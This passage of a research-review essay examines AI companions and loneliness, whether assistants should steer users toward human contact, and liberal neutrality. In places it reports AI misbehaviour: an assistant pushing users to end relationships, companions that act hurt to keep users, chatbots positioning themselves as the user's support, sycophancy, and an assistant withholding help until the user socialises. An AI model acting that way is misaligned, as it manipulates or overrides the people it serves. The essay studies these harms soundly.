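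*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less time with other people and, through that, to lower well-being, which suggests one way long-term use could do harm. Among people who kept using chatbots, those who spent more time with others in person reported higher well-being at the second survey, while how intensely they had used chatbots earlier had practically no direct link with well-being. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from spending less time with people and not from the chats themselves. But the same survey measured both in-person time and well-being, and unhappy people often go out less, so low well-being could instead be causing people to spend less time with others.

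### Who turns to companions, and who fares worse

People who use AI for company report more loneliness than others. In a French survey by the research institute CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for relational purposes said they always or often felt lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. The survey does not show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Heavier users reported higher well-being overall. But at the same intensity of use, people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used it for other reasons. This gap was about as large as the gap between single people and everyone else in the survey.

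The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively for companionship, and wider again among those who disclosed more about themselves. Stanford (2026), in its account of the study, calls the result striking because confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and well-being. One suggested reason is that a chatbot cannot confide in return. Another, suggested by the chat histories, is that people in distress already have low well-being and have more to disclose. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The two results were statistically significant only when the researchers defined companionship by users' stated main purpose, not when they defined it by how users described the relationship.

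The definition matters a good deal. Only 12% of users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 93% of those who shared their chat histories had at least one companionship conversation. The 12% may differ from the other users mainly in having nobody else for companionship.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and they disclosed more to it. They also had lower well-being than people with larger networks, and Zhang and colleagues found that using chatbots for companionship did not noticeably narrow or widen that gap.

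Overall intensity of use gave a different result. In the paper's model, well-being rises by 0.25 for each standard deviation of intensity in a person with an average network. That figure falls by 0.11 for each standard deviation by which the network is larger, so it is 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one above. Stanford's account links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. These people were worse off than others, but the heavier users among them reported higher well-being than the lighter users. The paper interprets the 0.11 decline as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of friends. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether this interpretation is right, or whether happier people simply enjoy the chatbots more.

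### Unequal effects

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, three researchers in Singapore, argue that researchers should ask who benefits from companions and who bears the risks, rather than whether companions are good or bad. They warn that without safeguards, the people who most need human support will be the most exposed to harm. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper and the worry that companions will replace friends for people who have none, while giving people with plenty of friends somebody to practise on.

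AI companions could widen the loneliness gap between isolated people and everyone else in two ways. Each hour of use might do more harm to isolated people, or they might spend more hours with companions. The Character.AI survey found no evidence that companionship use is worse for people with small social networks, but it did find that they are more likely to use chatbots for companionship. If personal AI conversations make people a little lonelier on average, as the French trial found, greater use alone would widen the gap.

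Lonely people may benefit more than others from a few minutes with an AI companion. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research by De Freitas and colleagues, reports that the loneliest participants got the most relief. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since people who score very high on one questionnaire tend to score closer to average on the next, whatever they do in between. But a real difference is plausible, because lonelier people have more loneliness to relieve. They also have the strongest reason to come back, so a companion could relieve someone's loneliness in the short term and displace their human relationships in the long term.

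### What users report, and people with few alternatives

Users often say companions help them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* examined more than 14,000 App Store reviews of Replika and found that about a fifth mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the rest. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. Another survey found that users felt closer to their Replika than to anyone in their lives except a family member.

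Such reports are good evidence that people value these apps, but weaker evidence that the apps make them less lonely over time. Someone who found Replika useless probably deleted it without writing a review. Enjoying an app is also a poor sign that it reduces loneliness, since the French participants liked conversations that, on average, left them lonelier. But a user who credits an app with keeping them alive may be right, and trials that average loneliness scores across thousands of mostly healthy people would not show that benefit.

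The case for companions is strongest for people with few alternatives, such as someone housebound who may go days without a visitor. Muldoon and Parke (2025), severe critics of the industry, acknowledge in *Cruel companionship* research suggesting that the apps offer cheap, accessible emotional support. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, told Fortune that a chatbot cannot replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. Without a comparison group, some of that decline could be due to attention from the programme's staff or the end of a bad winter.

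Social anxiety is a harder case, because an AI companion could help people practise socialising or help them avoid it. In a survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. A shy person might benefit from trying out a difficult conversation on a chatbot before having it with a colleague. But a chatbot that never looks bored or disagrees is poor preparation for people who do, and its easy company removes some of the pressure to face them. Guingrich and Graziano note earlier research in which chronic loneliness made people more distrustful of others and less motivated to approach them. Without a chatbot, such a person would often have nobody to talk to on a given evening, even if treatment or a patient friend would help more over a year.

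None of the trials lasting two weeks or more specifically recruited housebound or socially anxious people, so the results may not apply to those groups. De Freitas is also concerned about older people who have lost a spouse or a pet and have nobody left to look after. They could give a companion that appears to need them the care they might otherwise give to somebody else, especially if it acts hurt when they try to leave.

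### Compared with what

In the fifteen-minute experiment, the chatbot's measured benefit depended heavily on the comparison group. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to the chatbot. Their advantage was 11.7 points over people who did nothing, who became lonelier, and 3.7 points over people who watched YouTube. They had no advantage over people who talked to a stranger.

Each comparison tests something different. Comparing a chatbot with nothing shows whether it is better than sitting alone, which a good radio programme might also be. Comparing it with a journal is a stricter test, because a journal also gives people a daily task and a moment to reflect, so a chatbot that does better must offer something more. Comparing it with a stranger shows whether it can stand in for human contact. The French trial compared it with people's ordinary lives, including whatever company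 and solitude they had, which comes closest to what a person needs to know before making a chatbot part of their routine.

None of these trials compared a chatbot with a friend the person already had, partly because researchers cannot randomly assign friendships. Sam did not outperform a stranger who texted for two weeks, which is a fairly low standard. An old friend would presumably help more than a stranger, though not always, since friends can be tired or critical, or can be the reason someone feels bad.

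The benefit to any one user depends on what they would otherwise do with the time. A woman who cannot leave her flat and is awake at three in the morning may otherwise just lie there, and the experiments give her good reason to expect some relief. Martin's alternative is to talk to one of the friends whose messages he recently stopped answering, and no trial has measured how a chatbot would compare with that.

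## What happens when an assistant sends users back to other people

Redirection, an assistant's suggestion that the user turn to another person, needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI saw slightly more of each other, but this does not show that an assistant can achieve the same by suggesting it.

Redirection makes a user less lonely only if five things happen. The assistant must recognise that a suggestion would suit the situation, the user must accept it and then contact somebody, that person must respond well, and the contact must leave the user less lonely. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, a figure invented for illustration, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. Some of those users would have phoned a friend without the suggestion. But even a low success rate may justify a suggestion that takes one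 sentence, provided the failures do little harm.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an assistant makes such suggestions and then measured users' loneliness or contact with other people. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support*, searched for studies of chatbots and human connection up to June 2025 and could pool the results of eight in a meta-analysis. None of the studies they included measured whether people moved from a chatbot to human support. The evidence on each step therefore comes from research on other questions, much of which didn't involve AI.

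### Recognising the situation

Some users describe their situation clearly. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, was sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Martin's remark about his friends is much harder to interpret.

Even a fairly accurate assistant would often misjudge who is lonely. Suppose it detected 80% of lonely users and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. If one user in six is lonely, as the WHO estimates for people in general, among 600 users it would flag 80 of the 100 who are lonely and 100 of the 500 who are not. More than half of its suggestions would go to people who are not lonely. Some of them might still benefit, but others would be enjoying a quiet week or avoiding a friend who treats them badly.

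To make a good suggestion, an assistant also needs to know more than that the user is lonely. "Call a friend" doesn't help somebody who has no friends, and that person might do better with a local group. Asking the user a question first would prevent some of these mistakes and takes very little time.

### Accepting the suggestion and acting on it

Some people confide in an AI because they worry that other people would judge them or be burdened. In three studies by Shi and colleagues, between 63% and 76% of participants chose to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI rather than a human stranger. Those who chose AI expected a human to be much more judgmental, while those who chose a human expected no difference. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, were relieved that they could meet their emotional needs without burdening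 friends or family. Telling such people to talk to a friend doesn't address these worries, but an assistant that asked what was putting them off could.

Pressure can also backfire. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were told. Psychologists call this reactance. If an assistant urges Martin to message his friends three evenings in a row, he may not write to them, partly to show that the decision is his, or he may move to a companion app that never raises the subject. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants provoke this reaction. The risk is a good reason to phrase the suggestion as an offer and drop it if the user declines, though not a strong reason to avoid making it at all.

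Research on nudges gives a rough idea of how much a light suggestion can achieve. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 67% of people who had not been nudged. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes a pooled average too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found an average effect of 0.04, enough to move that person past only about 52%.

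Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero, because that average combines very different methods and choices. However, a suggestion to call a friend is not a promising kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues found that nudges worked best when they rearranged the options, for example by automatically enrolling people in a scheme they could leave. Automatic enrollment succeeds when people do nothing, but calling a friend takes effort and some courage.

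People who accept the advice may still not follow it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which programmes encouraging people to seek help for mental health problems improved attitudes toward seeking help but not, on average, whether people sought it. This gap between attitudes and action may be smaller for ordinary loneliness, because writing to a friend is easier than going to a clinic, but a trial that measured only whether users liked the suggestion would not detect it.

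### Whether the contact helps

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who messaged with a stranger for five minutes rated the stranger as much less judgmental than they had expected, a change of about one standard deviation. Asked whom they would choose next time, 45.5% of people who had talked to a human picked AI, compared with 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI. One decent conversation with a person may therefore make it easier to start another.

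However, people who had asked for a human got less emotional support from the strangers than they expected, even though the researchers had instructed the strangers to be supportive. Martin's friends will have no such instructions, and after weeks of silence one of them may be hurt or may not reply. A snub could leave him worse off than if he had never written. Flattering assistants may add to the problem, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had just used one expected to need more effort to make a friend understand them.

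The best evidence that contact reduces loneliness is the trial in which students texted a fellow first-year. But the researchers assigned the partners, so the students did not have to find somebody or risk a refusal, and the trial is evidence only for the benefit of contact once it has begun.

There is much more research on programmes designed to reduce loneliness. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pooled 280 studies and found a small to moderate effect in the first four weeks after a programme. A blog post about it, *The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*, gives the effect as 0.50 standard deviations and reports that the most effective programmes try to change how people think about others. Blodgett (2025), in *What works to reduce loneliness*, similarly ranks psychological therapy and structured social activities highest.

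*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 randomised trials of digital programmes with 6,062 participants. A negative number in the table means that loneliness fell more than in the comparison group.

| Type of programme | Trials pooled | Effect on loneliness, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, in a group | 6 | −0.34 | −0.52 to −0.15 |
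| Psychological, self-guided | 13 | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Social contact or support | 3 | −0.20 | −0.80 to 0.40 |
| Using social media less | 5 | −0.24 | −0.50 to 0.02 |
| Robotic pets | 2 | −1.17 | −2.24 to −0.11 |
| Conversational robots | 2 | −0.08 | −0.64 to 0.48 |

Advising a user to call a friend most resembles programmes that offer social contact or support, and there is too little evidence to show whether those help. Hansen and colleagues suggest that contact alone may not relieve loneliness in people who mistrust others or fear rejection, and note that support in befriending schemes often goes only one way. In a Hong Kong trial they reviewed, lonely people aged 50 to 70 learned to support others by telephone and became less isolated themselves. An assistant might therefore do more good by suggesting that a lonely user help a friend move house than ask a friend for sympathy.

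Many of these estimates are probably too high. About half of the trials compared a programme with a waiting list, which can inflate the effect, and the reviewers judged 21 of the 40 to have a high risk of bias. Most of the programmes also ran for weeks, so one sentence from an assistant is unlikely to match them. But an assistant could tell people that such programmes exist. Hansen and colleagues recommend studying digital tools for this purpose.

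### Doing more than suggesting

An assistant can do some of the work that keeps people from getting in touch when they intend to. If Martin wants to write to a friend after a long silence, it can help him find an opening that does not sound like an excuse. But the friend may value a clumsy message from Martin more than a polished one from a machine, so the assistant should probably help with the first line and leave him to write the rest.

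An assistant can also play the other person while the user rehearses a hard conversation. *VChatter* (2025) tested a system that simulates social situations for people with social anxiety. Ten participants used it over six days, and the researchers compared their anxiety and loneliness before and after. Ten people are enough to test whether the system is usable, but too few to show that it works. According to De Freitas, the evidence is tentative that companions help people in the rest of their lives. A rehearsal should at least end with a plan to have the real conversation, or rehearsing can become another way to put it off.

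Other designs treat the AI relationship as temporary. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes companions with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start, and role-play clearly marked as fiction, so that people practise skills they can use with others. These are untested design sketches. They draw on forum posts by people who had lost an AI companion. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. The harshest of the six replies to Martin, which cuts him off until he has seen somebody, could therefore distress him without bringing him closer to his friends.

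A chatbot can also take part in a conversation between two people. *REMINI* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that enters a group chat with a couple, two friends or two relatives and helps them recall happy times together. It asks each person to describe a shared memory, draws out details and feelings, and then asks what the memory means to them. It posts only when one of them tags it or presses a button to continue, so they can talk without interruption.

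The researchers tested Remini on 48 people in 24 pairs. Half of the pairs used Remini for one session, and the others used a simpler chatbot that gave them a few prompts and then mostly did not intervene. Positive mood, on a scale from 10 to 50, rose from 32.7 to 41.6 with Remini and from 31.0 to 35.5 with the simpler chatbot. Remini's users also felt more emotionally in tune during the session and found their partners more responsive. Ratings of closeness and relationship quality rose in both groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

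Remini's users spent a median of 57 minutes reminiscing, compared with 30 for the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time together. No pair reminisced without a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure loneliness or later contact. The result is promising for people who are already close, but Martin has been avoiding asking a friend to join him, and he would have to do that first.

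An assistant could instead introduce people to each other. According to *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, a commentary on the trial with first-year students, 33% of those paired with another student stayed in touch afterwards and 37% exchanged contact details, while 14% of those given the chatbot kept talking to it. This may be the strongest evidence for any of these designs, because the students' contact outlasted the experiment. But those students shared a campus and a stage of life. A service that matched lonely strangers would also have to keep out people looking for someone to exploit.

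### The trial that is needed

A developer could test redirection fairly easily. It would recruit adults who already use its assistant and agree to an experiment with the assistant's replies, then randomly assign each user to one of three groups for the whole trial. When the model judged that suggesting contact with someone might help, the assistant would carry on as usual in the first group and suggest contacting somebody in the second. In the third, it would ask what was stopping the user and offer practical help, such as drafting a message.

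Randomising people only at that moment allows a much smaller trial. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people per group. If the researchers instead randomised all users and only one in five received a suggestion, the average effect would fall to 0.02 standard deviations, and they would need about 39,000 people per group.

Researchers should record whether users accepted the suggestion, whom they contacted and how it went, to see which step failed if the suggestion didn't help. They should also measure loneliness and time spent with other people after three and six months, including among users who ignored the suggestion or left the product. Otherwise, a version that drove its loneliest users to another app could appear to have reduced loneliness. Interviews with a few of the users' friends would also be useful, since every trial so far has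 left them out.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require companion apps to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders in emotionally sensitive conversations and for human support when a user shows signs of danger. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They believe reminders may not work and could do harm, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

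Their best-supported claim is that users already know chatbots aren't human. They cite several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots despite being fully aware of this. In interviews by Manoli and colleagues, users likewise described deep attachment while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. A reminder gives such people no new information, so it seems unlikely to loosen the attachment.

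They also argue that reminding users that a chatbot is software could strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to create closeness. Evidence supports both points, but the conclusion is conjecture. Somebody who has known for a year that Replika is software may not confide in it more after another reminder.

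The third concern is distress. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, reports a case in which a chatbot's claims to be real made its artificiality more upsetting. These accounts show that knowing a chatbot is artificial can hurt, but not how often a reminder makes the hurt worse. Still, a reminder of something painful can hurt a person who already knows it.

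The most serious warning is that reminders might lead a vulnerable user to thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. There is very little evidence for this. A young person who died had expressed that wish in a final message, but this does not show that a reminder prompted it. The two researchers say only that this "may" happen, and they call for studies of when reminders help and when to pause them. The two universities' accounts include no trial of reminders, so their evidence is a better reason to test reminders than to abandon them.

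Evidence against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human does not count against suggesting that they see someone. A suggestion gives users something to do, and an assistant can hold it for a suitable moment, whereas an app can issue reminders by the clock. But both can hurt users by telling them what they already know. A user with no friends may feel lonelier after being asked, "Have you thought of talking to a friend?"

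### Emergencies

A user who talks about suicide needs different treatment from one who has had a lonely week, because the danger is immediate, the right person to turn to may be a crisis worker, and an assistant has much stronger grounds for suggesting help again after the user declines it. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined help up to ten times.

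Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it as soon as the simulated user refused, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. But once the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies. During the refusals, the Claude models rarely recommended outside help but asked about safety in nearly every reply.

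Chatbots that stopped urging users to seek help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide-prevention training instead teaches laypeople to ask what is keeping a person from getting help and then to connect them with it. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked about such obstacles. Asking about them would also be appropriate when a user is lonely but not in crisis, though repeating a referral ten times would not. Even in a crisis, nobody knows how much persistence works best, because the people declining help in this study were simulated.

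## The argument for staying neutral

Even if suggesting human contact worked, developers might still be wrong to make it the default. Liberal neutrality is the principle that those with power over others should not favour one view of the good life over another. Philosophers developed it for governments. Applied to assistants, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about how to live.
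2. How much company to keep is part of that disagreement.
3. Those with great power over others should not use it to act on contested views of the good life.
4. Developers of widely used assistants have such power.
5. So developers should not make their assistants favour sociable lives over solitary ones.

The argument applies only to what an assistant does unasked. It also allows suggestions based on something other than a view about how to live, such as a wish the user has already expressed.

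### Where the premises come from

Much of the support for the first two premises comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called for "different experiments of living", so that people could find out in practice which ways of life are worth having. He thought that the same way of life could invigorate one person and crush another, as a full social calendar plainly can. He also distrusted outsiders' judgments about a person's private affairs, because they rely on general presumptions that may be wrong and, even when right, are as likely as not to be misapplied to the particular case. An assistant that has read one sentence about Martin's friends is in much the same position as those outsiders.

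But Mill wrote that others may offer a person advice, and even press it on him, so long as he remains the final judge. He also thought politeness made people too reluctant to point out each other's faults. He opposed compulsion, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion. He would have objected if the assistant had cut Martin off until he had seen somebody, but probably not if it had made a suggestion that Martin could ignore. An argument from Mill for a stricter rule has to rest on scale. He feared that mass opinion was making everyone alike, and an assistant that gives the same advice to hundreds of millions of people could have that effect.

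In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American political philosopher John Rawls treats it as a basic feature of democracy that citizens hold conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral outlooks. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment: evidence is complicated, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because their experiences of life differ. Two people could agree on every fact about isolation and health and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a quiet life.

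In *Liberalism*, Ronald Dworkin (1978) based neutrality on equality, arguing that a government must treat its citizens with equal concern and respect, and that it fails to do so if it prefers one conception of the good life to another. In a later book he accepted that other people's examples and exhortations influence everyone, but he wanted that influence to be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people", not imposed by a political majority. This may be the idea that applies best to assistants, because a developer can change what an assistant says to everyone at once.

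Gerald Gaus explains in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* that Charles Larmore objected to Mill basing neutrality on the value of individuality, because that value is itself controversial. Someone who puts family duty and tradition first could reasonably reject neutrality based on individuality. Larmore based neutrality on respect instead. He argued that because people can think and act on reasons, anyone who imposes political principles on them should be able to justify those principles to them.

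In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong extended the demand for justification to gentle measures such as subsidies for the arts. In his view, a government that uses subsidies to improve people's choices treats them as unable to run their own lives well. A suggestion that Martin write to a friend is much more like a subsidy than a ban, so Quong's argument applies to it more directly than arguments about coercion do.

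Respect does not obviously require neutrality, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes respect for people's ability to reason from respect for the views they have reached. If respect means respecting Martin's ability to reason, an assistant can respect him by giving him an honest argument for seeing his friends, because he can weigh it himself. Taking sides is disrespectful only if respect extends to his views, and then mainly when he has thought them through and they are part of his sense of who he is. His remark about his friends may not express a view of that kind.

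### What has to be neutral

Philosophers also disagree about whether neutrality applies to the aim of a policy, the reasons for it or its results. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) defines each version for governments, and the definitions are easy to apply to a developer deciding how its assistant should answer Martin.

Neutrality of aim forbids any policy meant to make a particular way of life more or less successful. A developer violates it by having the assistant suggest writing to a friend if the developer's purpose is to get more people to lead sociable lives. The developer may still have the assistant ask Martin whether he wants the change to last, as long as the only purpose is to learn how to help him.

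Neutrality of justification requires that the developer's basic reason not involve a judgment about the value of a particular way of life. Suppose Martin had told the assistant in March that he wanted to keep up with two old friends. A reminder in June could be justified by his own wish, and even a developer that thought friendship overrated could approve of it. The same reminder would violate neutrality if the developer's reason was that a life with close friends is better than one without. Since the wording could be identical in both cases, the reply alone doesn't show whether it meets this standard.

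Neutrality of effect is much more demanding. It forbids a policy that makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless other policies offset the advantage. Almost every reply to Martin fails this test. A suggestion might make sociable lives slightly more common, and answering without comment might do the same for solitary ones, since people often take a neutral reply as approval.

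Depending on the baseline, neutrality of effect can require assistants to encourage relationships. If the baseline is life without an assistant, and assistants reduce social contact, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests, a developer would have to encourage enough contact to make up for the loss. People who want assistants to stay out of users' social lives therefore have a reason to avoid this version of neutrality.

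Patten is dissatisfied with all of these and proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires giving rival ways of life equal help, whatever the results. His example is a public field that any group may book for any sport. The rule treats softball players and cricketers equally, even though the softball players will benefit more if there are too few cricketers to form a team.

Outsiders could test an assistant for neutrality of treatment by reversing Martin's case. Suppose a woman writes, "I've stopped spending my evenings alone, and I feel better for it." If the assistant congratulates her but asks Martin whether he is sure, it gives more help to one way of life than to the other. The developer might defend the difference by pointing to the health risks of isolation, but it would at least have to make that argument openly.

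Patten also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other considerations can override. Premise 3 is easier to accept on this reading, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Developers would have a good reason not to favour sociable lives, but a large enough benefit to users could outweigh it.

### Solitude as a test

Hermits are the classic evidence for the premise that people reasonably disagree about company, because they suggest that some people who think carefully about it don't want much. Christian, Hindu and Buddhist traditions all include people who withdrew from society to pray or meditate, and whom others admired for it. Carthusian monks still spend most of the day alone in their cells. But they belong to a community that feeds them and would notice if they fell ill, and they spend years finding out whether the life suits them before committing permanently.

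Contented introverts are a far more common case. A woman who sees her sister once a month and reads most other evenings may be neither lonely nor in need of encouragement. Some autistic people find company exhausting because they have to watch their expressions and tone of voice throughout, and they may prefer short meetings or written conversation about a shared interest. Other autistic people want close friends and are lonely without them. An assistant that assumed an autistic user wanted solitude would make the same kind of mistake as one that urged everybody to go out more.

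These examples show a real disagreement that facts about health do not settle. A hermit can believe that isolation shortens lives and accept the risk, as mountaineers accept theirs. But the examples give only limited support to neutrality, because nearly all of these people have some human contact and disagree with others only about how much is enough. Few people of any outlook think it is good to have nobody to turn to when they are ill.

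The hermit and the introvert have also chosen their way of life, or discovered over the years that it suits them. Martin has said only that he stopped answering his friends and feels better. Because people disagree about solitude, developers have reason not to treat it as a defect, but that disagreement doesn't justify assuming that a particular person has chosen it. The assistant can avoid both mistakes by asking Martin what he wants.

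Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that its defenders see it as a generalisation of religious tolerance. Suppose good evidence showed that people who attend a place of worship are less lonely, and a developer therefore had its assistant suggest that Martin try one. Many people would object, including some believers, even if he could easily decline. Suggesting that he see a friend is less objectionable, because friendship is much less divisive than religion. But the example shows that a suggestion isn't neutral just because there is evidence that it would do people good.

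### From governments to companies

Most philosophers who defended neutrality were writing about governments, and not all of their reasons apply to companies. *Public Reason Revisited* places the duty to give publicly acceptable reasons on judges, legislators, other officials and candidates for office. Patten argues that governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. He imagines a local authority that spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and does nothing comparable for other pastimes. People who dislike lacrosse must pay for other people's enjoyment and have less to spend on their own.

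A developer cannot tax or imprison anybody, and like most businesses, it may cater to particular tastes. Nobody thinks a vegetarian restaurant wrongs customers who would prefer steak, because they can eat elsewhere. A user who dislikes an assistant's advice can likewise switch to another assistant, which is the best reason to doubt that developers have the kind of power that calls for neutrality.

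Being free to switch assistants only protects people who know that theirs is steering them and have a different one to switch to. Martin would notice a lecture about friendship but might miss a slight bias toward socializing across hundreds of answers. If the few companies whose models most people use all encouraged human contact in the same way, switching would make little difference.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, say that the principles behind political neutrality apply to private AI developers as well as states. One of their eight ways of approximating neutrality is to have a range of models with different leanings. If Martin could choose between an assistant known for encouraging people to seek company and one known for not commenting on how they live, there would be much less reason to require either to be neutral.

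There is direct evidence that assistants influence some people's private decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% on software development.

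In some of the severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, and some users decided to end relationships on that basis. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said the words did not sound like them. Claude's influence in these cases often pulled users away from other people, so an assistant can depart from neutrality by encouraging separation as well as by encouraging relationships.

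The 8% measures potential, because the researchers usually could not see what users valued or did afterwards. They found signs that users had acted out of line with their values in only 0.018% of conversations, although people who regret something rarely return to report it. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a mild case rated as moderate would still fall within that margin. Users had also nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received, so while the study shows that some people let an assistant decide who stays in their lives, it does not show that an unrequested suggestion would change many minds.

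One suggestion probably has little effect on one person, since the average effect of nudges may be close to zero. If so, encouraging one person to see others would do little to threaten neutrality, but it would also do little good. Both effects grow with the number of users. With a billion users, a default that changed what one person in a thousand did would affect a million people. Developers therefore have enough influence to need a good reason for steering people's social lives, but their duty to be neutral is weaker than a government's because they cannot compel anyone.

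Sharma and colleagues also take a position, which is that each person has to discover their own values and that an AI which substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them, even when it is trying to help. They rate an assistant as safest when it helps users clarify what they value and offers several perspectives, which is close to asking Martin what he wants. This ideal is contestable too, because a user who believes that values come from scripture or from parents may not accept that people should discover them for themselves, just as Larmore's traditionalist may not accept Mill's individuality.

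The study also found that users rated conversations with more disempowerment potential higher than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings could end up with an assistant that passes judgment on people's relationships without anyone there deciding it should.

### Whether any assistant can be neutral

Critics object that neutrality is impossible because every reply has effects. Fisher and colleagues make this argument about political questions, and most of it applies to social life. They say that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, that a moderate position is still a position, and that neutrality promotes values such as tolerance. If Martin is drifting away from his friends, an assistant that doesn't comment on his remark does nothing to slow the drift.

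According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher George Sher made a related point about governments. He argued that every political arrangement shapes what people want, so a government does not reduce their autonomy any further by shaping their wants on purpose.

Neutrality of effect is impossible because every reply has effects, but few philosophers defend that version. Supporters of neutrality never expected freedom to help every way of life equally. As Patten points out, even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to survive, and liberals do not think they owe those ways of life compensation.

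Neutrality of justification remains possible because it concerns the developer's reasons. A developer might have the assistant ask Martin what he wants because the question helps both sociable and solitary users get what they want. The question could still lead him to ring a friend, but the reason for asking it does not rank one way of life above another.

It also doesn't matter much that neutrality promotes values of its own. A referee can be neutral between two teams and still believe that players should follow the rules. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that are not neutral, in his case that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of the good.

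Sher's argument is harder to answer. People seem to mind being steered by someone who has decided what is good for them more than they mind unintended influences. That gives a developer some reason to avoid deliberate steering, even if steering would produce no worse results. But if a developer learns that its assistant is isolating people and changes nothing, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

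Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully know a decision-maker's intent, which would make neutrality of justification impossible to verify. Nobody can be certain of a developer's reasons, but published rules and internal documents provide evidence of them. Testing an assistant with reversed cases, like that of the woman who gave up her solitary evenings, can also show whether its behaviour fits the reasons the developer gives.

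Some of the paper's methods would suit Martin better than others. Refusing to discuss his friends would be even-handed but cold. Setting out several reasonable views of what he has done would be fairer, but the researchers warn that such answers tend to be long, and Martin was only making a passing remark. A short question would leave him just as free to decide for himself and be much more like conversation.

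### What neutrality fails to rule out

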